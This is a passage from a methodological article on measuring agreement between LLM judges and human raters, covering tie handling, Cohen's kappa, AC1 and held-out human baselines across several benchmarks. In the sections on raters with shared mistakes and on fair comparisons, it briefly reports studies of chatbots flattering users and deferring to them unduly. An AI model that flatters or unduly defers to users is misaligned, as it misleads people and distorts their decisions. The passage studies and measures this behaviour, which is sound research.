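Without ties, Claude-v1 agreed with humans 85 percent of the time, as often as GPT-4 did and more often than humans agreed with each other. With ties, it agreed with humans 54 percent of the time, nine points below the human figure. Excluding ties removed 52 percent of Claude-v1's comparisons and 36 percent of GPT-4's, probably because Claude-v1's verdicts flipped so often. On Chatbot Arena, Claude-v1 agreed with humans 84 percent of the time without ties and 53 percent with them.

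Applying the same rule to both sides is not enough to make the comparison fair, because a judge can reach 0.84 when its least reliable verdicts are excluded. An agreement figure that leaves out ties needs to be reported with the figure that includes them, or at least with the share of comparisons that were kept.

### Borrowing the human figure

Later papers sometimes use the MT-Bench numbers as a ready-made human reference. *MindTailor*, the study of emotional-support systems, makes two comparisons against the first-question figures from Zheng and colleagues, which put human-human agreement at 0.63 with ties and 0.81 without.

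Without ties, agreement among the paper's three LLM judges was between 0.82 and 0.91, which the paper describes as exceeding the human reference. But LLM judges can agree with each other for reasons unrelated to human preferences. In the Chatbot Arena data, GPT-3.5 and Claude gave the same verdict in 96 percent of comparisons without ties, while each matched the human vote in only 83 or 84 percent.

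The other is the agreement between its main judge, GPT-4o mini, and human experts, which was 0.64 with ties and 0.74 without. The paper concludes that the judge matches the human reference with ties and falls slightly short without them. If the paper had used the follow-up figures, 0.67 and 0.82, as its reference, the judge would have fallen short on both measures.

The experts in *MindTailor* also did a different task from the MT-Bench raters. Five people with graduate training in psychology scored replies to 100 Reddit posts from 1 to 5 on four qualities, then ranked the replies. They never voted on pairs, so *MindTailor* inferred their preferences from which reply had the higher average score. Using the rankings instead lowered the judge's agreement to 0.57 with ties and 0.66 without, so the choice of method alone changed the result by seven or eight points.

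The borrowed reference may well be unfair to the judge. The experts agreed poorly in their first round, and they rescored the most disputed samples with a more detailed rubric. Two of them might agree on far fewer than 81 percent of pairs, so the judge's 0.74 could match or exceed the agreement between humans. All five experts scored the same 100 samples, so converting their scores in the same way and comparing them with each other would show how often they agree.

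### Why the figure doesn't transfer

How often two people agree depends heavily on how different the texts are. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with humans, excluding ties, rose from 70 percent for closely matched models to nearly 100 percent for the most unequal ones. Agreement between humans presumably varies similarly. If so, the 81 percent partly reflects the choice of six models, which ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a base model with no training as an assistant. The replies that the experts rated in *MindTailor* all came from methods built on the same model, so they were probably harder to tell apart.

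Agreement also depends on the criterion being judged. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 among people who rated whether code summaries covered the right content, and 0.23 among students who rated how readable code was. Even the same people can agree more on one question than on another. The five experts in Huang and colleagues' study had pairwise kappas of 0.82 to 0.91 when they judged whether a formula was valid, but 0.62 to 0.88 when they judged whether a model had merely recalled it.

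The figure can also change with the raters. Zheng and colleagues voted on some of the MT-Bench answers themselves. On the first question, excluding ties, they agreed with each other 87 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the recruited experts. Their figure comes from only 31 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance, but GPT-4 also agreed more often with the authors (92 percent) than with the experts (85 percent). A judge at 0.84 would be above the experts' 81 percent but below the authors' 87 percent.

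The tie rule is the easiest of these conditions to overlook. If a study forces every rater to choose a winner, raters who would have called a tie have to guess, and their guesses stay in the data. The 0.81 is too strict a reference for that study, because it comes from raters who could opt out of the close cases. If a study instead counts ties as a third verdict, the comparable figure from the same votes is 0.63 or 0.67. Haldar and Hockenmaier make the more general point that raw agreement can't be compared across studies, because the amount due to chance depends on how many labels there are and how often raters use each one.

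A study can measure how often its own annotators agree with each other with fairly little work. *EUDAIMONIA* did so with 90 comparisons between pairs of annotators. A sample that small has a margin of error of at least six points either way, but it comes from the study's own task, raters and labels.

### The misplaced citation

When a paper sets a judge's 0.84 beside a human figure of 0.81, it is comparing its judge with the people who voted on MT-Bench in 2023. The source for that comparison is Zheng and colleagues' paper. It also reports that on follow-up questions, GPT-4 agreed with humans 84 percent of the time when it scored answers one at a time, while humans agreed with each other 82 percent of the time. Chiang and Lee report neither number.

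The two papers may have been mixed up because they appeared within a couple of months of each other, both propose language models as a substitute for human evaluation, and each has an author called Chiang (Cheng-Han Chiang in one, Wei-Lin Chiang in the other). Zheng and colleagues also cite Chiang and Lee among earlier work that tried the same approach. Correcting the citation would lead readers to the tables, where they could see that 0.81 excludes every tie, but it still wouldn't make 0.81 the right reference for a new task.

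## What 0.84 means after correcting for chance

A study has to correct for chance agreement even if it compares its judge with its own annotators and uses a single tie rule. Some of the matches behind an agreement of 0.84 would occur even if both raters labelled at random, and how many depends on how often they use each label. Cohen's kappa corrects for these matches and is easy to calculate for yes/no labels.

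Suppose the judge and the human each label a share q of the records "yes". If they assigned their labels at random, both would label q² of the records "yes" and (1 − q)² "no". The agreement expected by chance is therefore p_e = q² + (1 − q)², and kappa is (0.84 − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

| Yes/no split | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa at 0.84 agreement | Agreement needed for a kappa of 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
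| 50/50 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 80/20 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 90/10 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.94 |

With a 90/10 split, the raters agree only two percentage points more often than they would by chance. The table below shows the full breakdown for 100 such records.

| | Judge: yes | Judge: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: yes | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Human: no | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge labels "no" two of the ten records that the human rejected, and random labelling would label one of them "no". If "no" means that a reply is harmful, this judge misses eight of the ten harmful replies. A judge that labelled every record "yes" would agree with the human on 90 records, six more than this one, but its kappa would be 0.

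The correlation between the two sets of labels is also 0.11, whether measured by Kendall's tau-b, Pearson's r or Spearman's correlation, which are always equal on yes/no labels. To calculate tau-b, note that the two raters put 82 × 2 = 164 pairs of records in the same order and 8 × 8 = 64 in opposite orders, a difference of 100. Each rater gives different labels to the two records in 90 × 10 = 900 pairs, so tau-b is 100 / 900, or 0.11. Rao and Callison-Burch show that the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which are common in research on classifiers, also equal tau-b on yes/no labels. Kappa equals all five here because the judge and the human say yes equally often.

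### Careful raters and skewed labels

A well-known objection to kappa is that it can be low even when both raters are careful. If two raters each give the correct label 91 percent of the time, whichever label is correct, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 84 percent of records regardless of how many deserve a yes. But their kappa is 0.68 if half of the records deserve a yes and only about 0.43 if 90 percent do. Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox.

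*High Agreement and High Prevalence* warns that the paradox tends to appear when one outcome makes up more than 60 percent of cases, and recommends using Gwet's AC1 instead of kappa above that level. The threshold looks cautious, since the two imaginary raters still have a kappa of 0.67 at 60 percent.

AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two labels, the estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is one label's share of all the ratings. This estimate shrinks as the labels become more skewed, so for the same raw agreement AC1 rises while kappa falls. At an agreement of 0.84, AC1 is 0.68 for a 50/50 split, 0.76 for 80/20 and 0.80 for 90/10. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a case in which all the raters' agreements were on the same label, and kappa was negative while AC1 was very close to the raw agreement.

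That stability is a drawback if the judge's job is to find the rare label. The judge that says yes to everything has an AC1 of 0.89 but a kappa of 0. AC1 also can't be used to check whether a judge has reached a kappa threshold, because values of the two coefficients are not comparable, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out.

Kappa does depend on the sample as well as the judge, as the objection says, but a low kappa on skewed data may still reflect a real problem. Kappa can be fairly high on such data if the judge finds the rare cases. In an example from Rao and Callison-Burch, a human labels ten of 100 records "yes", and the judge labels five of those ten "yes" and every other record "no". Agreement is 0.95 and kappa is 0.64. When the rare label matters, the two-by-two table is the most useful thing to publish, because readers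 can compute any of these coefficients from it and see how many rare cases the judge missed. Ten rare cases are too few to estimate the miss rate well, so a study may need to collect more of them deliberately.

### The same agreement, different scores

Neither agreement nor kappa shows much about how lenient a judge is. Suppose a human passes 60 of 100 answers. One judge also passes 60, but it fails eight that the human passed and passes eight that the human failed. Another judge passes 76, which are the human's 60 plus 16 that the human failed. Both agree with the human 84 percent of the time, and their kappas are 0.67 and 0.64. Yet the first judge would report a success rate of 60 percent, and the second would report 76 percent for the same system.

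Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) found such gaps in practice in *Judging the Judges*. They had nine models answer 400 trivia questions and 13 judges (11 LLMs and two simple text-matching rules) mark each answer correct or incorrect against reference answers. They chose an easy task so that human disagreement would not obscure the judges' errors, and individual humans matched the human majority 98.5 percent of the time.

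Almost all the judges had high percent agreement with the humans, but some with more than 90 percent agreement gave a model a score more than 10 points away from the human score. These agreement rates are presumably averages over several models, because on any single set of answers the gap can't exceed the share of disagreements. Llama-3 8B agreed with the humans well over 80 percent of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.59.

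That 0.59 is Scott's pi, which estimates chance agreement from the average of the two raters' label frequencies, whereas kappa uses each rater's own frequencies. Thakur and colleagues used kappa in an earlier version of the paper but switched because its correction adjusts for a difference between the raters that the coefficient is supposed to measure. The two coefficients are equal when the raters have the same label frequencies, so pi has the same problem with skewed labels. They are also close for the lenient judge above, whose pi is 0.63 and whose kappa is 0.64.

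Judges with a pi above 0.80 gave scores within about 5 points of the human scores, so pi, which corrects for chance, was a better guide to scoring accuracy than percent agreement. It was a poor guide to which judges could rank the nine models. Mistral 7B had a pi of 0.66, and a rule that only checked whether the answer contained a reference answer had 0.64, but their rankings had Spearman correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 with the human ranking, about the same as GPT-4 Turbo's. A judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient gives the wrong scores but can still put the models in the right order.

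### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest comparison of agreement and kappa for LLM judges. It covers about 541,000 judgments by 21 judges from nine providers, including models released up to March 2026. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with human preferences, JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning or kept it very short, so the results may understate what reasoning models can do.

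On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human verdict in 79 to 85 percent of comparisons, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's kappa was between 33.8 and 41.3 points lower than its raw agreement. Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 all had agreement of about 0.84, with kappas of 0.47, 0.46 and 0.44 respectively.

Chance can't explain the whole drop from an agreement rate of 0.80–0.85 to a kappa near 0.48, although Norman and colleagues say it does. They put chance agreement at about a third, as it is for three equally common verdicts, but an agreement rate of 0.85 would then give a kappa of 0.78. The reported kappa is probably lower because the two figures cover different comparisons. The paper's agreement rate leaves out comparisons that the humans called a tie, while its kappa seems to include them.

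With a chance level of a third, a kappa of 0.48 implies raw agreement of about 0.65, very close to the 66 percent that Zheng and colleagues found between GPT-4 and humans on MT-Bench with ties included. So roughly 20 points of the drop seem to come from putting the ties back and roughly 17 from correcting for chance.

On RewardBench, which has no ties, the drop from agreement to kappa averaged only about 10 points. The judges' higher agreement explains this better than less balanced labels, the explanation Norman and colleagues give. They had randomised the order of the answers, which makes the labels nearly even. When two labels are equally common, kappa is 2p − 1 for an agreement of p, so the drop is 1 − p, or 16 points at 0.84 and 6 points at 0.94. The kappas on RewardBench fit this formula closely.

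The ranking of the judges also changed from one benchmark to another. The table gives agreement, kappa and rank by kappa for four of the 21 judges.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.85, 0.51 (1st) | 0.96, 0.84 (2nd) | 0.96, 0.90 (1st) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84, 0.47 (5th) | 0.66, 0.28 (20th) | 0.89, 0.77 (17th) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.84, 0.44 (13th) | 0.82, 0.63 (8th) | 0.94, 0.89 (2nd) |
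| Minimax M2.7 | 0.83, 0.43 (17th) | 0.87, 0.72 (5th) | 0.92, 0.83 (10th) |

Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places between MT-Bench and JudgeBench, the largest shift in the study, and 11 of the 21 judges moved by at least four places. Part of this is noise, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differ in kappa by less than a point on average. The rest makes sense because preferring the answers that people prefer and recognising a correct answer are different skills. A judge with 0.84 agreement on MT-Bench may therefore be good or bad at checking mathematics. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4 had the same agreement on MT-Bench to two decimal places, but their kappas on JudgeBench were 0.28 and 0.63.

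A judge can also repeat its verdicts almost perfectly because it favours one position. When Qwen 3 8B judged the same MT-Bench comparisons again, its reliability was 0.99, but the answer in its favoured position won about 69 percent of the time. So, in addition to reporting kappa, Norman and colleagues recommend showing every pair in both orders, repeating the test at least three times and using at least two benchmarks, one of preferences and one of correctness.

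Kappa can be lower still on other data. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five judges with human votes on about 4,000 pairs of answers. The median kappa was 0.22, far below the 0.6 threshold the study had set in advance. Two cheap models, Haiku and Flash-Lite, agreed with the votes more closely than two larger Anthropic models. A kappa this low doesn't by itself show that the judges are poor, because two people voting on the same pairs might not agree much more often.

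### Ties, abstentions and what to report

Some judges can decline to give a verdict, for example by answering "cannot assess". Rao and Callison-Burch use an invented set of 100 records, on which a human and a judge each abstain 20 times, to show how much the treatment of these answers matters.

| Treatment of abstentions | Records counted | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 70 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
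| Count them as a no | 100 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Keep them as a third label | 100 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

Leaving abstentions out measures the judge's performance only on records where both it and the human give a verdict. If the abstentions are mostly on hard records, the result is weak evidence about the full set. Counting abstentions as a no scores a judge that abstains the same as one that rejects the record. Keeping them as a third label also tests whether the judge and the human abstain on the same records. Ties in a comparison require the same choice, which is why the MT-Bench figures differ so much with and without them.

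The correlations also stop being equal when there is a third label, "cannot assess". They depend on the number assigned to that label, which need not be halfway between yes and no. An agreement coefficient may need a stated weight for each kind of disagreement, since confusing a yes with a no is usually worse than confusing a yes with "cannot assess".

Rao and Callison-Burch also examined 24 papers on LLM judges and found that few explained how they had handled ties, abstentions or invalid answers. Repeating one statistic under several names seems to be less common, because by Rao and Callison-Burch's coding, the papers that reported several correlations mostly did so for graded scores, where the correlations differ.

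They end with an 11-point checklist, which can be condensed as follows:

- State the type of judgment (yes/no, preference, ordered score, continuous score, or labels that allow abstention) and the level of averaging.
- For yes/no labels, report agreement together with kappa, and at most one of the five equivalent correlations.
- Give the two-by-two table, or at least precision (the share of the judge's yeses that are right) and recall (the share of true yeses that it finds).
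- Say how ties, abstentions and invalid answers were treated, how common they were and what share of the records remained.
- If there are more than two labels, state the weight of each kind of disagreement.
- Mark a criterion as not applicable if the human or the judge gave every record the same label, instead of dropping it or scoring it as zero.
- For a panel of judges, report one coefficient for their agreement with each other, and a separate table for each judge.

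Following this takes little extra work, because nearly all of it comes from counts that researchers already have. For the 90/10 example, they would report an agreement of 0.84 and a kappa of 0.11 on 100 yes/no labels with no abstentions, along with the table, and few readers would then conclude that the judge is human-level.

### Counting near misses

Researchers can also raise an agreement rate on a 1-to-5 scale by counting scores one point apart as a match. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) report agreement both for exact matches and for scores within one point. They asked models whether it was acceptable for a government to restrict a particular right, and GPT-4.1 rated each answer from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). Two graduate students rated 100 of the answers to check GPT-4.1's ratings.

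| Raters | Same score | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and first student | 80% | 97% |
| Judge and second student | 62% | 98% |
| The two students | 56% | 95% |

The judge agrees with each student more than the students agree with each other on both measures. But the agreement scores span 24 points on the stricter measure and only three on the looser one, and the student the judge agrees with more is different on each measure.

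Counting scores within one point as agreement also increases the agreement expected by chance. Two people who picked scores from 1 to 5 at random, each equally often, would give the same score 20 percent of the time and be within one point 52 percent of the time. A judge that gave every answer a 3 would be within one point of every human score except the 1s and 5s. An agreement of 0.84 within one point would be a weak result in this study, where two students were within one point of each other 95 percent of the time even though they gave the same score only 56 percent of the time and had a kappa of 0.43.

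The one-point tolerance is also large compared with the effects Samway and colleagues measured. On a separate set of 20 scenarios, the models' average scores for written answers differed from the average human rating by 0.18 to 0.85 points. Random errors of a point would mostly cancel in such averages, but a judge that always scored one point too high would shift every average by a full point and still have 100 percent agreement within one point. A weighted kappa is a better way to give credit for near misses, because it also corrects for those expected by chance.

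### What "substantial" means

Papers often describe kappa values in words, using a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists the scale's bands.

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

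On this scale, an agreement of 0.84 is substantial with a 50/50 split, moderate with 80/20 and slight with 90/10. Anyone who mistakes 0.84 for a kappa would call it almost perfect in all three cases.

The boundaries are conventions that Landis and Koch acknowledged were arbitrary but considered useful. The statistician Douglas Altman later published a slightly different version. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* notes that what counts as good agreement depends on the use, then shows both versions side by side.

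*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* advises against using such labels. They are subjective, and they were designed for one kind of kappa, but researchers apply them to other coefficients that give different values for the same data. Researchers also usually ignore sampling error when they apply the labels. With 100 records and an even split, a kappa of 0.68 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.82, which runs from moderate to almost perfect.

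A high agreement label doesn't make a judge human-level either. In the first version of *Judging the Judges* (2024), which still used kappa, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.84 on the trivia answers. That counts as "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale, but it was 12 points below the figure for the human raters.

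## Which humans the judge is compared with

An agreement of 0.84 can put a judge above or below the human raters. This depends on how often the raters agree with each other, and on whether researchers compare the judge with one person at a time or with a pooled label. A pooled label contains fewer individual mistakes, so the same judge usually agrees with it more often. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) kept the models' labels fixed and replaced the individual coders with the majority label of three coders, which raised Krippendorff's alpha by 0.08 on average.

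### From agreement to accuracy

A simple model shows how much the reference matters. Suppose each record has a correct label, yes or no, and every human gives that label with the same probability a, whichever it is. Suppose also that all raters make mistakes independently. Two humans agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is H = a² + (1 − a)².

If H is 0.81, as on MT-Bench without ties, each human is right with a probability a of about 0.89. A judge that is right with probability j agrees with one human with probability ja + (1 − j)(1 − a). For that agreement to reach 0.84, j must be about 0.93, which makes the judge more accurate than the humans.

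Now suppose the 0.84 is agreement with the majority label of three humans. The majority is right when at least two of the three are, which has probability a³ + 3a²(1 − a), or about 0.97. A judge that agrees with this label 84 percent of the time is right about 86 percent of the time. A fourth human would agree with the label on about 87 percent of records. The judge is therefore slightly worse than a human, even though 0.84 is higher than 0.81.

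The table repeats the calculation for two other levels of human-human agreement.

| Humans agree with each other | Each human is right | Judge is right, if 0.84 is with individuals | Judge is right, if 0.84 is with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 85% | 98% | 88% |
| 81% | 89% | 93% | 86% |
| 89% | 94% | 88% | 85% |

A judge whose agreement with individual humans is 0.84 does better than the humans if they agree with each other less than 84 percent of the time. If the 0.84 is instead its agreement with the majority vote of three humans, the judge does better only if the humans agree with each other less than about 78 percent of the time.

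The human in this comparison has to come from outside the panel, because a panel member's own label helps decide the majority. With three raters and two labels, the average member matches the panel's majority (1 + H) / 2 of the time, or 90.5 percent when H is 0.81. Expecting a judge to match that rate would be unfair, because its label doesn't count toward the majority.

### When raters share their mistakes

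The assumption most likely to fail is that humans make mistakes independently. Suppose that a tenth of the records are so misleading that every human labels them wrongly, and that humans make independent mistakes on the rest. If they still agree with each other 81 percent of the time overall, each is right on only 79 percent of records, rather than the 89 percent implied if all their mistakes were independent. A judge that was always right would agree with each human 79 percent of the time and look slightly worse than a human. To reach 0.84, a judge would have to repeat at least about half of the humans' shared mistakes. Comparing the judge with the humans' majority vote doesn't help, because the majority makes the same mistakes.

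LLM judges also tend to make different kinds of mistakes than people do. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Correlation* that the usual agreement coefficients assume random errors, which change when a person repeats the task. An LLM mostly repeats the same errors. It can therefore misread every record of a certain type while its overall agreement stays as high as a human's.

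The model also requires the question to have a right answer. It suits "Does the reply mention a price?" better than "Is the story enjoyable?", because a rater who disagrees with the others about enjoyment hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

Conlon and Schwardmann use this reasoning in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, their study of how flattering chatbots affect people's choices. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, read each conversation and marked which arguments from a list the chatbot had raised. Four research assistants did the same for a sample of 160 conversations. The judge agreed with the assistants more often than they agreed with each other (79.0 against 72.9 percent). Conlon and Schwardmann explain this by the accuracies mentioned earlier, 0.93 for the judge and 0.84 for a human.

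This explanation is plausible because both agreement rates compare one rater with another on the same conversations, and there is usually a right answer about whether a chatbot raised an argument. However, a model with two free accuracies can fit almost any two agreement rates, so the fit is weak evidence. A better test would use only the cases where two assistants agreed. If the explanation is right, the judge should match them about 90 percent of the time.

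The judge's advantage also depended on the question. On how flattering the chatbot was, the judge's correlation with the assistants was 0.45, compared with 0.22 between assistants. On how much the chatbot agreed with the user, the judge's correlation with the assistants was lower than the correlation between assistants (0.30 compared with 0.42), but the difference was not statistically significant.

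### Fair and unfair comparisons

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had GPT-4o judge replies to people who described a personal conflict and asked whether they had been wrong. The judge decided whether each reply suggested any wrongdoing by the person asking. Three of the five authors labelled each of 300 replies. GPT-4o matched the majority label 81.5 percent of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 75.2 percent of the time.

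The judge's 81.5 percent agreement is six points higher than the humans' 75.2 percent only because the judge is compared with the majority of annotators, while the humans are compared with one another. Under the accuracy model, annotators who agree 75.2 percent of the time are each right about 85 percent of the time, and one more annotator like them would match the majority on 81.4 percent of replies, almost the same as the judge. Jain and colleagues don't claim that the judge does better than the humans. They compare its 81.5 percent with the 83 percent that an earlier study reported for the same judge and prompt.

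*EUDAIMONIA* makes a fair comparison because its figures for the judge (86.7 percent) and the humans (88.9 percent) both measure agreement between two individual raters on the same 90 responses. The kappas are also close, at 0.71 and 0.76. A judge with 0.84 agreement would have been about five points below the agreement between these annotators, but almost nine points above the agreement between the annotators who labelled the replies about personal conflicts.

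In a second validation in the same paper, six annotators labelled 180 new responses, 20 for each of nine rules about social behaviour, with two people labelling each response. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with an annotator 82.2 percent of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 86.7 percent of the time. An overall figure can hide large differences between rules, so the table also gives the figures for four of the nine.

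| Rule | Two annotators | Claude Opus 4.6 and an annotator |
|---|---|---|
| All nine rules | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| No fabricated personal information | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| No deliberately human-sounding speech | 75.0% | 82.5% |
| No undue deference to the user | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| No unsolicited flattery | 90.0% | 70.0% |

Twenty responses per rule is a small sample, so most of these differences could be noise. The result for flattery is more convincing because GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did even worse on it, at 65 percent each. The overall figure would mislead a researcher who used this judge to measure flattery.

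The two kappas of 0.84 from Huang and colleagues aren't comparable, because one compares the judge with the pooled label of five experts and the other compares the experts with each other. The formula used earlier for Chiang and Lee's correlations suggests that an expert would score about 0.90 against the average of the other four, so the judge probably did somewhat worse than an expert would. Huang and colleagues also report the judge's kappa with each expert separately. These kappas ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 and are fairer to compare with the experts' kappas with each other.

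Sometimes the judge still scores higher than the humans after the correction. In Bamberger and colleagues' study of persuasive arguments, the judge matched the majority on 72 percent of pairs. On average, about 65 percent of the people who compared a pair sided with its majority. Counting each person's own vote toward the majority raises the human figure, but the judge's is still about seven points higher.

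### Separating clear records from disputed ones

An overall agreement figure also mixes records on which people agree with records on which they don't. Elangovan and colleagues separated the two by grouping records according to the share of people who chose the most common label. One of their datasets, MNLI, contains about 10,000 pairs of sentences. Five people labelled each pair by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the humans and for Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge.

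| Records | Share of records | Humans with each other | Judge with human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge appears to equal the humans overall, but it is behind on the clear records and ahead on the disputed ones. Elangovan and colleagues argue that the apparent equality is an illusion created by noisy human labels. They support this with a simulation in which a third rater labels records at random. If two people disagree on a yes/no question, a random label always matches one of them, so it can't agree with them less than they agree with each other. With enough disputed records, even a random labeller can appear as good as a human.

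The percent agreement figures for the same data show how the choice of reference decides the result. The judge matched the human majority on 82 percent of records, and there are three human figures to set beside it:

- Two humans agreed with each other on 80 percent of records, so the judge looks better than human.
- The average human matched the panel's majority 88 percent of the time, so the judge looks clearly worse. But each person's own label counts towards that majority.
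- A person held out of the panel would match the majority of the other four about 84 percent of the time, judging from the published shares and counting a tie among the four as half a match. The judge is then about two points below a human.

Only the held-out figure treats the human roughly as it treats the judge.

The choice of human reference can also change which judge looks best. Elangovan and colleagues had several models rate the relevance of news summaries. On the summaries that people disagreed about most, Mistral Large had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the median human rating, and Claude 3 Sonnet had 0.36. When the reference was a single annotator, Sonnet was slightly ahead, with 0.22 to Mistral's 0.19.

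Grouping records by how much the humans agreed biases the comparison with the judge. The humans' alpha of 1.00 on the unanimous records is guaranteed, because any disagreement would have put the record in another group. This makes the comparison unfair to the judge on unanimous records and to the humans on disputed ones.

### Three software benchmarks

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* deals with both problems. Junda He and colleagues reanalysed three published software-engineering benchmarks, using the judge that each original study had found to be the best:

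- Code summaries: 1,163 descriptions of Java or Python code. Three people scored each from 1 to 5 for content adequacy, conciseness and fluency. The judge was GPT-4-turbo.
- Commit messages: 400 notes in which developers describe a change to their code. Six people scored each from 0 to 4 for how well it explained what had changed and why. The judge was GPT-4.
- Code readability: 124 pieces of Java code, which nine computer science students scored from 1 to 5. The judge was Mistral Large.

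The pooled label is the median human score, and the agreement measure is a version of Krippendorff's alpha that penalises larger differences more. The study defines three gaps between humans and the judge, and a positive gap favours the humans.

The raw gap is the humans' alpha with each other minus the judge's alpha with the pooled human label. This is the usual comparison, and it gives the judge a less noisy reference than the humans have.

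The matched gap replaces the first of those terms with the matched human baseline, which is computed here by scoring each rater against the median of the other raters.

The pairwise gap avoids pooling altogether. It is the average alpha between two humans minus the average alpha between the judge and one human.

| Task and criterion | Judge with pooled label | Humans with each other | Held-out human with pooled label | Pairwise gap |
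|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries, content adequacy | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 | +0.25 |
| Java summaries, conciseness | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.56 | +0.13 |
| Java summaries, fluency | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.52 | +0.31 |
| Python summaries, content adequacy | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 | +0.12 |
| Python summaries, conciseness | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.54 | +0.20 |
| Python summaries, fluency | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.56 | +0.16 |
| Commit messages, what changed | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 | +0.17 |
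| Commit messages, why | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 | +0.04 |
| Code readability | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 | +0.07 |

In the usual comparison, the judge is ahead on two of the nine criteria, code readability and the reasons in commit messages. Humans are ahead on all nine when measured by either the matched baseline or the pairwise gap. The confidence interval of the pairwise gap excludes zero for every criterion except readability, where the humans' lead could be due to chance.

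GPT-4's result on the reasons for a change most closely resembles the 0.84 argument. GPT-4 scored 0.75, which is higher than the 0.69 between humans but lower than the 0.78 a human scored against the same kind of reference. A paper that reported only the first comparison could have called GPT-4 better than human.

The judge is compared with the median of the whole panel, while the held-out human is compared with the median of one person fewer, which is slightly noisier. This gives the judge a small advantage, so it can't explain the humans' lead. The method also works poorly with small panels. In a panel of three, the median of the remaining two ratings is hardly less noisy than a single rating, which is why the held-out figures for code summaries are only a few points above the raw ones. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* recommends at least four raters.

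### Controls for selection

When all three raters gave a code summary different scores for content adequacy, GPT-4-turbo seemed to agree with the pooled label far better than a human did. Its alpha was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while the matched human baseline was about zero. GPT-4-turbo's lead was 0.43 in both languages.

To test whether this reflected the judge's skill, the researchers had each human rater take a turn as the judge. A summary counted as disputed when the other two raters disagreed about it. The human judge also seemed far better than human, with a lead of 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead under the same procedure was only 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python.

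This happens because a summary counts as disputed when those particular raters gave it different scores, so their agreement on it has to be low. Any outsider, whether a person or a model, has an advantage because their scores played no part in the selection and can still fall near the middle of the panel's.

The commit messages have six raters, enough to split the panel. Three raters decided which messages were disputed, and the other three supplied the human scores. The effect of each correction is easiest to follow on the disputed messages scored for why a change was made:

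| Comparison | Judge's lead |
|---|---|
| Humans with each other (raw gap) | 0.24 |
| Held-out human (matched gap) | 0.06 |
| Held-out human, with a split panel | 0.03 |

Neither of the two smaller leads is convincing, and the matched one is not statistically significant. But GPT-4 kept a small but significant lead of 0.07 in the pairwise comparison, so it may be about as good as a human on these messages.

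The researchers also checked the unanimous messages, on which the humans' alpha is 1.00 by definition. When they held out one human and used only the other five to decide which messages were unanimous, the held-out human scored 0.93 for what had changed and 0.76 for why. GPT-4 still scored significantly lower on both. Elangovan and colleagues' main finding, that judges fall short where people agree, therefore holds in this fairer comparison, though the shortfall is smaller than the gap from 1.00 suggests. On readability, the same check reduced Mistral Large's shortfall from 0.27 to 0.13, which was no longer significant.

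### Newer judges

Three frontier models did not close the gap. The table compares their alpha with the pooled label on five of the nine criteria.

| Criterion | Held-out human | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries, content adequacy | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Java summaries, conciseness | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
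| Commit messages, what changed | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit messages, why | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
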